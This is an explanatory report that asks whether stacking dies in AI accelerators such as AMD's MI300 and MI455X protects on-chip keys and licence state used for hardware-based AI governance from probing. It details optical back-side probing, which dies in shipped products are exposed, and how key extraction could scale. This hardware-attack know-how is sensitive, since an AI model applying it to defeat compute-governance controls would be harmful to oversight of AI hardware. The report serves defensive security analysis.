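# Does 3D die stacking by itself protect AI accelerators from probing?

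## What probing is and what a stack of dies puts in its way

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Its package contains one or more dies, each a single piece of silicon carrying a circuit. Chip makers long placed dies next to each other, but some now bond them on top of one another, which saves space and shortens the wires between them. Stacking also leaves part of the circuitry under other working silicon. Probing means reading signals inside a running chip with a needle, an electron beam or light, and a die looks harder to reach when another die covers it. The question is whether stacking can therefore replace a purpose-built tamper barrier.

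Whether stacking protects a chip from probing matters mainly for proposals to govern AI through its hardware, because most accelerator owners otherwise have no reason to attack their chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes several such proposals. In location verification, servers in known places ping the chip, and the delay of its reply sets an upper limit on its distance from them. In offline licensing, the chip needs an active licence, which computation uses up, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) develops a licensing design in which thousands of small "security blocks" each keep a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each authorised operation.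 At zero, the block shuts off the logic it controls.

Schemes like these store signing keys, licence state and records of use on the chip, where its owner must not be able to copy or alter them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that this is very different from ordinary chip security, which mostly protects a user's data from outsiders. Here the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Someone who copied a signing key could send false reports that look authentic.

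Congress has come close to requiring some mechanism of this sort on exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The committee text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would accept software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, so keys on the chip are one option among several.

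Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes keys that Nvidia already fuses into its H100 accelerator at manufacture. The chip's firmware checks and its signed reports about its own state, known as attestation, rely on these keys. But CNAS notes that designers of commercial mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker who holds the hardware, and Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between today's attestation and attestation that would withstand a state with physical access.

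Barriers built to stop probing are quite different from a second die. O'Gara and colleagues separate measures that make tampering harder (tamper-resistant), measures that let an inspector notice it (tamper-evident) and measures that react to it, for example by deleting keys when someone opens the enclosure (tamper-respondent). Their candidates include an active mesh that surrounds the device and senses intrusion, and enclosures whose own manufacturing variations generate the key, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. None of these is ready to use on accelerators. Much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, while an accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and its enclosure has to let that heat out without weakening the barrier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, was not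 explicitly written with nation-state attackers in scope. It cites estimates that hardware able to resist such attackers would take 18 months to 4 years to develop.

Manufacturers already stack dies to make chips faster, so any protection from stacking is a side benefit. O'Gara and colleagues list advanced packaging among the trends that can make it harder for attackers to find a security feature inside a chip. Petrie suggests hiding some security blocks in the logic layers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory dies that sit beside the compute dies in an accelerator's package. Both remarks are about difficulty, but neither gives a measurement of it. A plain die also can't detect its own removal or wipe any data. On its own, it can do little more than make probing harder, and how much harder depends on the chip's structure.

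### Through the metal or through the silicon

A die is a thin slab of silicon with its circuit on one face, called the front side. Manufacturers form the transistors there, then build many levels of copper wiring on top of them, separated by an insulator such as silicon dioxide. The silicon behind the transistors, called bulk silicon, supports the circuit but takes no part in computing. The bare face opposite the circuit is the back side.

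Huang (2023) notes in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that the names "front" and "back" follow the chip designer's view, not the user's. In a flip chip, a common mounting for fast processors, the die lies front side down on small solder bumps, with its plain back side facing up. *Millimeter-Wave Propagation within a Computer Chip Package* (2018) lists the layers of one such package from the top: heat sink, heat spreader, 0.489 mm of bulk silicon, copper wiring, solder bumps, and a ceramic carrier half a millimetre thick. The circuit itself is only a thin layer at the bottom of the die.

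An attacker who comes in through the front side has to get past dense wiring. The top level is often a waffle-like grid that distributes power and, in Huang's account, hides the logic below it. An electron microscope can't see past this level on its own because it images only the surface. To reach a particular wire further down, the attacker needs a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that cuts into a chip and deposits metal at sub-micrometre scale. The attacker uses it to open a hole and bring the signal up to where a needle can touch it. Petrie notes that the most common type of FIB can't resolve the features of chips below about 7 nm. In a flip chip, the front side also faces the circuit board, so the attacker must first detach the chip and then find another way to power it.

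The back side is much more open, because silicon lets near-infrared light through. Silicon absorbs light mainly when a photon has enough energy to free an electron. Photons carry less energy at longer wavelengths, and beyond roughly 1,100 nm they have too little, so the light passes. Huang puts the change between 1,000 and 1,100 nm, and estimates that even at 1,000 nm a slab 0.3 mm thick may pass about a tenth of the light. Metal reflects light at all these wavelengths because its electrons are already free to move. Infrared light that enters through the back side therefore crosses the bulk silicon, reaches the transistors, and reflects off the lowest level of wiring. Optical probing relies on the reflected beam, which changes slightly with the electric fields at the transistors.

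*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) traces the back-side techniques to engineers who had to debug circuits under many layers of metal. These techniques belong to failure analysis, the industry's practice of locating defects in chips, and attackers can use the same tools. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) calls direct access to the silicon surface a strict requirement. The surface must also be polished, and the silicon must not be highly doped, because the added impurities make it absorb more infrared light.

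Flip chips suit optical probing fairly well. Huang reports that in one popular flip-chip package, makers already thin and mirror-polish the silicon for cooling. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) classes optical probing of flip chips as non-invasive because usually only a heat sink covers the back.

A single flip-chip die has little protection against probing through its back, and adding a layer of blank silicon would not help much. Metal would help, as would anything that left the instrument without a clean surface to look through. Whether a second die provides these protections depends on how the maker joins the two dies and which way each one faces.

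### How makers join dies

Packages with several dies come in two broad forms. In 2.5D packaging, the dies lie side by side on an interposer, a wiring layer that is often itself silicon. In 3D packaging, they are stacked, and metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals vertically through a die. *3D Integration* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019), a review of what stacking could do for hardware security, also lists monolithic 3D chips, in which the manufacturer builds several layers of transistors one after another instead of joining finished dies. Only the vertical arrangements can bury circuitry under other circuitry, because in plain 2.5D packaging the outer face of each die still faces the lid.

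The older joint between stacked dies is the micro-bump, a small ball of solder, with epoxy filling the space around it. Hybrid bonding does without both. Copper pads on one die meet copper pads on the other, and the insulator around them meets insulator. Arjunamahanthi, Kottur and colleagues, in *The Future of Electronics Packaging Is Chiplet Architecture*, describe the process in five steps:

1. **Polish.** A chemical and mechanical polish levels the copper pads and the surrounding insulator together. If it takes off too much copper, the pads end up recessed and touch badly.
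2. **Activate.** Cleaning removes polishing residue and copper oxide, and a surface treatment makes both materials readier to stick.
3. **Align.** A machine places the die by optical and infrared marks. For pads less than 5 µm apart it has to hit the target to within 200 nm.
4. **Bond.** The two surfaces touch under controlled pressure at a fairly low temperature. The insulator grips first, through weak forces between molecules.
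5. **Anneal.** At 200 to 300 °C copper atoms diffuse across the boundary and the metal grains grow, until each pair of pads forms a single piece of metal.

The same paper gives a minimum spacing of 30 µm or more for micro-bumps and under 10 µm for hybrid bonds. On a square grid, micro-bumps therefore allow at most about 1,100 connections per square millimetre, while hybrid bonds allow more than 10,000. The higher density is enough for a designer to split one function between two dies and send its signals back and forth across the bond. Hybrid bonding also reduces the height of the joint from 20–30 µm to 5 µm or less.

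For an attacker, the difference is mostly mechanical. A micro-bump joint has a gap containing solder, which can be melted. A finished hybrid bond has neither, so removing the upper die would probably destroy it. The extra silicon can be thin, however. Arjunamahanthi and colleagues discuss dies that are less than 50 µm thick and bend like membranes during assembly. That is about a tenth of the thickness of the bulk silicon in the 2018 package.

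### Which face stays outside

Two dies have four faces. Two of them meet at the bond, one looks towards the lid and one towards the circuit board, so some face of each die stays outermost whatever the maker does. This is the order of layers for someone working down from the lid, with a lone flip chip for comparison:

| Arrangement | Top die | Lower die |
|---|---|---|
| Lone flip chip | silicon, transistors, metal | (none) |
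| Face-to-face | silicon, transistors, metal | metal, transistors, silicon |
| Face-to-back | silicon, transistors, metal | silicon, transistors, metal |
| Back-to-back | metal, transistors, silicon | silicon, transistors, metal |

Face-to-face bonding puts both front sides in the middle of the stack, so a needle or an ion beam has to go through a whole die to reach either one. The top die's back side, however, is as exposed as it would be in a single flip chip, and infrared light can pass through its silicon to the transistors. The lower die is much better protected from above, because its transistors sit behind two full sets of wiring. Its underside is also silicon, but the TSVs and solder connections there supply the stack with power, so an attacker who removes them has to replace them somehow for the chip to run.

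In a typical flip-chip, face-to-back stack, both dies lie front side down. The top die's back side faces the lid, so that die is as exposed as it would be alone. The top die's transistors and metal cover the lower die's back side, and the metal blocks light from above. In taller stacks, the top die's back still faces the lid, and the dies in the middle have no outer face.

Knechtel and colleagues prefer back-to-back bonding because it hides both back sides, where light can easily enter. But it leaves both front sides, the traditional target of needles and ion beams, on the outside, so the researchers would add a protective shield to the outer metal.

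How well 3D stacking protects an accelerator from probing therefore depends largely on which die holds the secret. In a face-to-face or face-to-back stack, a key in the top die gets no added protection against light from above, while moving it one die lower puts at least one full set of wiring in the light's path.

### What kind of secret

Burying a circuit under another die also protects live secrets better than static ones. A live secret, such as a decrypted key in a register or the allowance in one of Petrie's blocks, exists only while the chip has power. A static secret, such as a key that the maker wrote into antifuses (tiny elements that a high voltage changes permanently), is part of the chip's physical structure and survives without power. To read a live secret, the attacker must reach the right transistors while the chip still has its power, its cooling and the connections it needs,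 so every layer in the way may have to keep working. To read a static secret, the attacker can take the chip apart without keeping it working, and the upper die is just more material to remove.

Many secrets take both forms in turn. Krachenfels and colleagues describe the root key, which a chip stores unencrypted in permanent memory and uses to unlock its other keys. Even if that memory resists reading, the chip has to load the key into ordinary memory cells to use it, and some cryptographic circuits leave it there afterward. Burying the storage therefore still leaves the key exposed if the decryption runs in the top die.

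A chip can avoid exposing secrets to probing by storing none. Petrie's main design holds only a public key, wired into the circuit, and uses it to check licences that an authoriser signs elsewhere with the private key. An attacker would gain nothing by reading the whole chip, but might still gain something by altering it. This approach works for licensing but not for verification schemes, where the chip must store a secret of its own to sign its reports.

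Probing is also more worthwhile when many chips share a secret. If a maker programs the same key into every unit, an attacker can take months and wreck dozens of samples, and a single success still compromises every unit. Krachenfels and colleagues give this as the primary reason anyone would invest so much effort in one device. If each chip has its own key, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip. Petrie recommends unique secrets, and sets the defender's goal as preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Even at one day per chip, extracting 10,000 keys with one instrument would take about 27 years.

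Unique keys also have limits. All chips of one model share a layout, so an attacker can develop a method on a chip whose key is already known and then use it on others, as Krachenfels and colleagues did in their experiments. The second buried key may therefore be far easier to extract than the first. One key may also be enough for false reporting, because a forger with the signing key of a single genuine accelerator could pass off other hardware as that chip until somebody revoked the key.

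## How dies are stacked in accelerators on the market

The best-known AI accelerators, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, place compute dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, so no other circuit covers the back of a compute die. AMD stacks dies in its Instinct accelerators, and its engineers have published enough about them to show which die is underneath.

### Compute on top in the MI300 series

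AMD builds the MI300 products from a common set of dies. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) describes the MI300A, which combines ordinary processor cores and accelerator cores in one package. Four I/O dies and eight stacks of HBM sit on a silicon interposer, attached by micro-bumps. AMD hybrid-bonds the compute dies on top of the I/O dies. Three of the I/O dies carry two accelerator dies each, and the fourth carries three processor dies.

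According to AMD's white paper on the series, the MI300X has eight accelerator dies and no CPU dies, and the MI325X uses the same arrangement with newer memory. *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis*, by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, also describes the compute and I/O dies as hybrid-bonded above the interposer.

The compute dies lie front side down, like an ordinary flip chip. *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025) explains that AMD put them on top to give the back of their silicon a path to the heat sink. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (Dhavaleswarapu, 2024) shows landing pads on each compute die lined up with TSVs in the I/O die below. TSVs come out at a die's back, while wiring covers its front, so the I/O dies probably lie front side down too, which would make the stack face-to-back.

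From the lid side, infrared light can therefore reach the compute dies as easily as it reaches a single flip chip, and stacking covers only the I/O dies. An attacker coming from below would have to get through the interposer, the micro-bumps and then the I/O dies' own wiring.

How well stacking protects a model's weights depends on what each die does. AMD puts the arithmetic units, the scheduler and a 4 MB cache in each compute die. The I/O dies hold a much larger shared cache, 256 MB in total, along with the memory interfaces and the network that connects all the dies. The weights pass from memory through the buried cache to the exposed compute dies, where the chip calculates with them. Burying the cache therefore does little to protect the weights if an attacker can read them just as easily in the compute dies.

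The package also contains silicon with no circuitry, which the assembly needs for mechanical stability. Smith and colleagues show these structural and carrier pieces in their cross-section of the MI300A. So although the compute dies are the outermost active dies, plain silicon may lie over or beside them.

### Why the hottest die ends up outside

An early concept for the same line of AMD processors reversed this arrangement, putting HBM on top of the accelerator dies and another active die beneath them. This would have buried the compute circuitry under several layers of memory. Smith and colleagues write that AMD dropped the concept mainly because the assembly was too complicated for the schedule and the heat would have exceeded what cooling systems could then remove. The assembly was complicated because each accelerator die would have covered 100 mm² or more and the stack had more than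 two layers. In the MI300A, AMD kept an active die under the compute dies but moved the memory to the side.

The cooling problem comes from having the heat sink on one side only. Most of the heat from a lower die has to leave through the die above it. As a rough rule, the lower die runs hotter than the upper one by

ΔT ≈ P × R

where P is the heat the lower die produces and R is the thermal resistance between the two. A designer can reduce R with a better joint, or reduce P by putting the cooler die underneath.

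In the MI300A, according to Smith and colleagues, the TSVs can deliver more than 1.5 amperes per square millimetre to the compute dies, while the I/O dies get a further 0.5. If both ran at those limits and at the same voltage, the compute dies would produce about three times as much heat per unit of area, so swapping the two would roughly triple the heat that has to cross the joint. These figures are supply limits, not measurements, but the thermal simulations in the same paper are consistent with them. Under a compute-heavy load, the hot spots are on the accelerator dies. A memory-heavy load spreads the heat more evenly, with visible contributions from the memory interfaces and the links between I/O dies.

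*3.5D Advanced Packaging Enabling Heterogenous Integration of HPC and AI Accelerators* (2024) describes a 750 W MI300X package with a metal thermal interface, the layer that carries heat out of the package. An attacker would have to remove this metal before probing with light, and then cool the chip some other way. But a single-die accelerator also needs cooling, so stacking contributes little to this obstacle.

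Makers thus tend to leave the compute die exposed to keep it cool. A maker who buried it under another die would have to accept lower power or pay for better cooling. A small security circuit produces little heat, so it could go in the lower die with almost no effect on cooling.

### Logic underneath memory

AMD has also sold processors with the logic at the bottom. Its 3D V-Cache adds a die of fast memory on top of a processor die. In the first generation, the extra die raised the shared cache from 32 MB to 96 MB (Chip Scale Review, 2022). These are general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators, but they show that a maker can ship compute logic under memory when the heat allows it. AMD designed the cache die for low power, and the whole processor uses far less power than an accelerator.

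*2nd Generation 3D V-Cache Enablement* (Alam, Mandalapu and colleagues, 2024) describes the second generation as a face-to-back stack in which both dies lie front side down. Solder bumps on the underside of the processor die connect it to the package. The cache die is hybrid-bonded to the back of the processor die with a minimum pitch (the centre-to-centre distance between adjacent connections) of 9 µm. Pieces of structural silicon, bonded to the processor die with oxide, fill the space the cache die leaves free.

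A stack like this covers less of the processor with circuitry than it seems to. In the first generation, AMD ran the cache die's power TSVs mainly through the gaps between the processor's own cache blocks. The added cache therefore sits mostly above the existing cache, and many of the processor's cores probably lie under plain structural silicon. A secret in one of those cores might have no other circuitry above it.

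Infrared light could reach the cores if AMD put no metal under the structural silicon. The path looks fairly clear in the published layout, because all of the processor die's wiring is below its transistors. The layers above the transistors are the die's own thinned silicon, the bonding oxide and the structural silicon, and near-infrared light can pass through all three. An oxide bond also needs no copper pads, unlike the hybrid bond under the cache die. But AMD may have laid metal across the whole back of the processor die for some manufacturing reason, and the structural silicon may contain enough impurities to absorb much of the light. Only a measurement on a real part would show whether the light gets through.

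*Packaging Developments From ECTC 2022* (Patel, 2022) reports that the first generation also had a final piece of support silicon over the entire assembly, and an IBM engineer independently confirmed its presence. Hybrid bonding required thinned dies, and this piece made the assembly rigid again and raised it to the height of an ordinary processor die. It has no circuitry either, so it adds thickness and another surface that reflects some light, but no wiring to block the view.

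The processor die can also work without a second die covering it. Chip Scale Review describes isolation circuits that handle the connections left floating when no second die is attached. AMD sells the same basic processor die with and without the second die, and Smith and colleagues note that the MI300A reuses the processor dies of AMD's EPYC server chips. An attacker could therefore study the die in a product where it is uncovered before trying to reach a covered copy.

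HBM puts logic under many more layers of memory. Each stack has a logic die at its base, with eight memory dies above it in the MI300A and twelve in the MI300X, according to Dhavaleswarapu. Light from above would have to pass through all of them to reach the logic. The logic layers where Petrie suggests hiding some security blocks are thus the most deeply buried circuits in a typical accelerator package. But they are outside the compute dies, so a block hidden there can control computation only through signals that leave the stack.

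Memory makers have mostly used micro-bumps to join the dies in these stacks. Vardaman still listed hybrid bonding in HBM as a future application in 2025, although Samsung had demonstrated a hybrid-bonded stack of sixteen dies. Vardaman estimates that hybrid bonding could reduce thickness by 10 to 15%. SK hynix, another memory maker, compared the two methods in a stack of eight dies and found that hybrid bonding had 22.8% lower thermal resistance. Lower resistance would weaken the case for keeping hot logic on the outside, because a buried die could produce more heat for the same rise in temperature.

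### Counting the connections between two dies

An attacker who removes the upper die cuts every connection between it and the lower one. On a square grid, the number of connections per unit of area is one divided by the square of the pitch:

n = 1 / p²

With the pitch in millimetres, this gives the number per square millimetre. Halving the pitch therefore quadruples the number of connections.

| Pitch | Connections per mm² | Example |
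|---|---|---|
| 210 µm | 23 | coarse solder bumps |
| 55 µm | 330 | micro-bumps |
| 35 µm | 820 | finest micro-bumps in the MI300A |
| 17 µm | 3,500 | first-generation V-Cache, as measured |
| 9 µm | 12,300 | hybrid bonds in the MI300A |

AMD's figures fit this arithmetic. Dhavaleswarapu gives 500 to 800 wires per square millimetre for pitches of 35 to 45 µm, and 12,000 to 30,000 for hybrid bonds that attach single dies to a wafer. Thirty thousand wires per square millimetre corresponds to a pitch of just under 6 µm.

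The connection pitch of the first V-Cache is less certain. Patel reports that TechInsights found a 17 µm pitch in the production part, although AMD had used 9 µm when comparing its technology with micro-bumps. At 17 µm, the product would have little more than a quarter of the advertised density. Smith and colleagues later give 9 µm for both V-Cache and the MI300A. Part of the gap may come from wording, since Alam and colleagues call 9 µm a *minimum* and designers can space connections more widely. Manufacturing technology may also have advanced between the two generations.

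Patel puts the V-Cache die at 6 mm by 6 mm. A full grid over that area would have about 125,000 connections at 17 µm spacing and 444,000 at 9 µm. The real number is lower because the designers also needed room for other circuits between the TSVs. Some connections also matter more to an attacker than others. The MI300A's I/O dies draw their own power from below, so removing a compute die would cut off its signals without directly cutting the I/O die's power. The I/O die might not do anything useful in that state, however.

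### Accelerators released since the MI300

The MI350 series keeps the compute dies on top. DGT Industrial's *At Its Advancing AI Event, AMD Reveals New GPUs, Software, and Systems* (2025) describes them as hybrid-bonded above the I/O die. According to AMD's white paper on the design, the company made the compute dies on a newer process and reduced the number of I/O dies from four to two. Each I/O die grew much larger as a result.

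AMD launched the next accelerator, the MI455X, on 23 July 2026. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported that Helios, the rack system built around it, was already in production. The chip has eight compute dies, and AMD bonds four to each of its two "fabric and cache" dies (XPU.pub, 2026). The compute dies sit on top, and the two fabric and cache dies share an interposer with twelve stacks of HBM and two separate I/O dies (Mynavi News, *AMD Instinct MI455Xを読み解く、HBM4と2nmでAI特化へ*, 2026).

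In the MI455X, AMD moved the L2 cache from the exposed compute dies, where it was in the MI300 series, to the covered base dies. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) gives the cache's size as 192 MB, split evenly between the two base dies. ServeTheHome places the memory controllers and the main network there as well. The I/O functions, which in the MI355X shared a die with the fabric and cache beneath the compute dies, now have their own dies at the side, with no compute die over them.

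A security feature that relies on being buried in the stack could become exposed in the next generation because an engineer rearranged the dies for speed or cost. A redesign can also bury a part that was previously exposed, as happened with the L2 cache.

Other makers may choose a different orientation. Broadcom, which designs custom accelerators for large cloud companies, announced a packaging platform in December 2024 that bonds dies face to face. This covers the lower die from above better than the MI300's I/O dies are covered. But if the maker puts the die that does most of the computing on top, where it is easier to cool, that die will be the exposed one.

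### Where the keys are

These layouts would answer the question about keys if makers said which die holds them. AMD has published only part of that information. Its white paper on the MI455X places the silicon root of trust, the circuit that prevents the chip from running untrusted firmware, "on MI455X GPU SOC". SOC stands for system on a chip, but the package has a dozen logic dies, and the term doesn't identify which one holds the circuit.

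The same white paper describes a cryptographic unit that encrypts traffic between accelerators. The unit is part of the interface that links them, but AMD does not name the die that contains this interface when describing the unit. If the interface is in the separate I/O dies, as their name suggests, no other die covers the silicon that holds the keys for this traffic. If it is in the fabric and cache dies instead, the compute dies cover it.

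AMD says the I/O dies in its MI300 series contain "system infrastructure". That could include a security processor, but the processor could also be elsewhere. AMD may be withholding such details deliberately. Mynavi News remarks that the company released no high-resolution version of the picture that would show the inside of the MI455X's dies. Such secrecy slows attackers only until someone takes a chip apart and maps it, and it also prevents buyers and regulators from checking whether the keys are stored in a buried die.

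The table lists what is known about each stack. None of its entries locates a signing key or a security processor.

| Product | Orientation | Joint and pitch | Outermost active die | Buried die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300A, MI300X, MI325X (shipped) | compute dies front side down, probably face-to-back | hybrid bond, 9 µm in the MI300A | compute dies: arithmetic units, L2 cache; also processor cores in the MI300A | I/O dies: 256 MB cache, memory interfaces, network |
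| AMD MI350X, MI355X (shipped) | compute dies on top | hybrid bond | compute dies: arithmetic units, lowest levels of cache | I/O dies: fabric, larger cache, I/O functions |
| AMD MI455X (launched July 2026) | compute dies on top; I/O dies at the side | hybrid bond | compute dies: arithmetic units; I/O dies: external links | fabric and cache dies: L2 cache, memory controllers, network |
| AMD processors with second-generation V-Cache (shipped) | face-to-back, both front sides down | hybrid bond, 9 µm minimum | cache die: additional L3 cache | processor die: cores and their caches, partly under plain silicon |
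| HBM stacks in the MI300X (shipped) | memory above logic | micro-bumps | top memory die: stored data | remaining memory dies; logic die: memory interface |

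## Design arguments for stacking as protection, and the shields they add

AMD stacks dies to make its processors faster, but other engineers have recommended stacking as a security measure since at least 2008. They make three claims. A chip company can hide a design from its factory by having the factory make only part of the stack. A rival who buys the finished chip will struggle to work out its circuit. Someone who owns the chip will struggle to read the signals inside it while it runs. Only the third claim directly concerns keys in an accelerator, and it has had the least testing.

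The other two claims are about the chip's design, not its data. An attacker could know every detail of the design without knowing the key in any particular unit. Hiding the design still helps a little, because an attacker has to find the register that holds the key before reading it, but they only have to find it once per chip model.

### Keeping the design from the factory

Split manufacturing divides a chip's production so that no untrusted factory sees the whole design. Usually, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a trusted plant adds the rest. Tezzaron's *3D-ICs and Integrated Circuit Security* (2008), a two-page white paper from a company working on stacked chips, extends the idea to several dies. The designer scatters the parts of a circuit over the dies so that each die makes no sense by itself. A trusted plant then adds the wiring that joins the parts,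 and bonds the dies together. Tezzaron reported no test of the scheme.

Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Best of Both Worlds*, designed a stacking defence in detail and then attacked it. They assume that the foundry can get the previous model of the chip, either because it made that model or because it can buy one and take it apart, and can then concentrate on whatever is new. Their defence splits the circuit between two face-to-face dies and shifts the connection points so that matching ones no longer line up. A trusted plant adds wiring between the dies to link the right points.

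Suppose d₁ signals run from the lower die to the upper one, d₂ run the other way, and each has exactly one destination. The number of possible wirings is then

d₁! × d₂!

Ten signals in each direction give about 13 trillion possibilities. The right one may still be easy to find, because design software tends to put connected parts close together and some pairings would create logic loops that the real circuit doesn't have. Patnaik and colleagues wrote an attack that uses these hints, and they helped it by always including the correct connection among its candidates. On four small test circuits, it finished in ten seconds to an hour, but only 23 to 31% of the connections it chose were correct. On four larger circuits, it hit the 72-hour time limit.

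The protection can add overhead, which reached 60% on larger circuits when the researchers sent as many signals as possible back and forth between the dies. Dividing the circuits with signal timing in mind added much less, and some large circuits did better than on a single die. The researchers also considered making the sensitive part in a trusted factory with older technology. In their comparison, a circuit took about twelve times as much area in 180 nm technology as in 45 nm, so only about 8% of the gates could move to the older die if both dies were to stay the same size. All these figures come from computer-generated layouts, not fabricated chips.

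For an accelerator, split manufacturing could stop a foundry from copying the licensing circuit or planting something in it, but it wouldn't stop the owner from reading a key, because the owner receives the complete chip with all its wiring. *Security Advantages and Challenges of 3D Heterogenous Integration* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, IEEE Computer, 2024) likewise presents stacking mainly as a way to improve trust in the supply chain, and warns that it may open new routes for attack. The article's keywords include split manufacturing and side channels, but not probing.

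### Keeping the design from a buyer

A buyer who wants to copy a chip can remove its layers one at a time and photograph each. Tezzaron argued that a stack "effectively thwarts" most such attempts. Because the dies' front sides face each other, the outside is blank apart from the connection pads. Prying the dies apart would destroy the circuits, and etching evenly through each die's silicon would be extremely difficult. The company gave no results from anyone who had tried.

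Designers can also add camouflage, which uses circuit elements that look the same under a microscope but work differently. Patnaik and colleagues put theirs in the wiring between the two dies. Each "switchbox" connects four inputs to four outputs, using magnesium for the real connections and magnesium oxide for the dummies. Once exposed, the magnesium quickly turns to oxide too, and etching fluids dissolve both. The buyer can see which signals enter and leave a box, but not which input goes to which output.

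A buyer with a second, working chip can get around some of this with a SAT attack, which uses a logic solver called a SAT solver to find an input on which the remaining candidate wirings would give different outputs. The attacker applies that input to the working chip, discards every candidate whose output doesn't match, and repeats. One of the small test circuits has at least 56 signals crossing between the dies. At four signals per box, it needs 14 boxes with 24 possible settings each, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The attack still recovered the circuit in about ten hours. It took no more than 16 hours on any of the four small circuits, but failed to finish the larger ones within 72 hours.

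Camouflage between dies therefore seems to slow a buyer down, at least in simulation. But 72 hours of computing is a weak test if the attacker is a state that could spend months. Stacking may contribute most by reducing the extra power and area that camouflage needs. Knechtel and colleagues cite a camouflaged gate for ordinary flat chips that needs 5.5 times the power and four times the area of a plain one. A scheme for monolithic 3D chips increased power by 25% and delay by 15% on average, and reduced area by 43%.

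### Reading the chip while it runs

Tezzaron came closest to discussing probing in a passage on voltage imaging, which records the changing voltages in a live chip and can reveal the contents of its memory. The company conceded that this "would still be of use" against a stack, but expected the layers of wiring to produce overlapping images and the silicon and bonding material to blur and weaken the signal. That may be true of a die deep in the stack. The argument is much less convincing for the outermost die, because the surface that looks blank to a camera is the bare silicon that optical probing needs. Infrared light passes easily through silicon, and Tezzaron itself described thinning each die aggressively.

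Valamehr, Huffmire and colleagues, in *A Qualitative Security Analysis of a New Class of 3-D Integrated Crypto*, consider a hypothetical encryption co-processor that a maker could bond to an ordinary processor when a customer wanted one. They assume an attacker who has the device and might tap the wires between two separate chips. Bonding replaces those wires with TSVs inside the stack. It also encloses the co-processor's memory, so an attacker can't chill a memory chip, move it to another machine and read what remains in it.

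Both benefits are real, but the comparison is with two chips on a circuit board. Valamehr and colleagues do not consider a co-processor on the same die as the main processor, which would also have no exposed wires. They are also inconsistent about physical attack. They write that the stacked co-processor has "complete physical isolation from the outside world" while it runs, but a page later they accept that an ion beam can expose new parts of a chip to probing, and that stacking by itself only adds material to cut through. Their list of threats does not include optical probing.

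Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) are more confident in *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security*. They write that an attacker can't remove layers from a stack without harming its normal operation, and that the upper layers shield the lower ones from attacks that observe light from the circuit. They did not test either claim. They posted the paper online on 26 August 2025, and Semiconductor Engineering's *HW Security* presented it as new, but it probably dates from 2016, since Patnaik and colleagues were already citing a conceptual study by Gu as "gu16" in 2018. The paper is therefore weak evidence about today's accelerators. Its claim about light also doesn't apply to the outermost die.

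Paul Kocher, a cryptographer who then led the Cryptography Research division of the chip company Rambus, told Semiconductor Engineering that stacking makes it difficult to drill through a chip without destroying it. Rambus also quotes him as saying that the extra layers, thickness and connections make "mechanical types of probing, manipulation, and microscopy" much harder.

Kocher is probably right about drilling. At the 9 µm pitch of the MI300A's hybrid bonds, a round hole 50 µm across would cut about 24 connections if the grid is full, along with any upper-die circuits at that spot. A narrower hole would do less damage but would be harder to cut and to work through. If the chip has to keep running, the attacker needs to find a spot where it can tolerate the damage.

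But many attacks don't involve drilling. An attacker who uses light removes the heat sink and looks through the silicon, which leaves the outermost die's circuits intact. Side-channel attacks don't require a hole either. Test circuits may also offer a way in. John Ferguson of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Approaches To Limit Cyberattacks On Hardware* that standard test features can trace connections through all the dies in a package, and that someone might be able to misuse them. Kocher's remark is a good argument that stacking hinders needles and ion beams, but it has little bearing on other attacks. He also didn't regard tampering as the most urgent problem, since chips already contained so many accidental bugs.

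Kocher also suggested spreading a key across several layers, so that an attacker would have to reach all of them. This could help while the key is in storage, but the complete key is exposed wherever the chip combines the pieces to use it.

More recent comments from industry go further than Kocher's. Sylvain Guilley, chief technology officer of the security company Secure-IC, told Semiconductor Engineering that the middle layers of a stack are "almost impossible to reach". Mike Borza of the design company Synopsys was more cautious. He compared the difficulty to that of reaching a secret inside an ordinary chip, and added that a laser could still cause faults. Neither cited an experiment. Guilley's claim also doesn't apply to a stack of two active dies, like AMD's compute and I/O dies, because it has no middle die.

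### More suppliers, and less that anyone can inspect

The argument against stacking is that each extra die is another place to hide malicious circuitry. Semiconductor Engineering describes how a supplier could slip a Trojan die or interposer into a package, where it would stay inactive until it received a certain command or a timer ran out. X-ray and thermal images are harder to interpret when there are several layers, so an inspector may have to destroy the chip to find the implant. Finding nothing in that chip is then only weak evidence that the rest of the production run is clean.

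Electronic Design's *Malefactors expected to attack 3-D ICs* also reports that malicious circuits will be easier to hide in stacks, partly because testers have limited access to each die. Rao, Sasan and Savidis's *Analysis of the Security Vulnerabilities of 2.5-D and 3-D Integrated Circuits* adds that an untrusted die could leak user data or circuit details.

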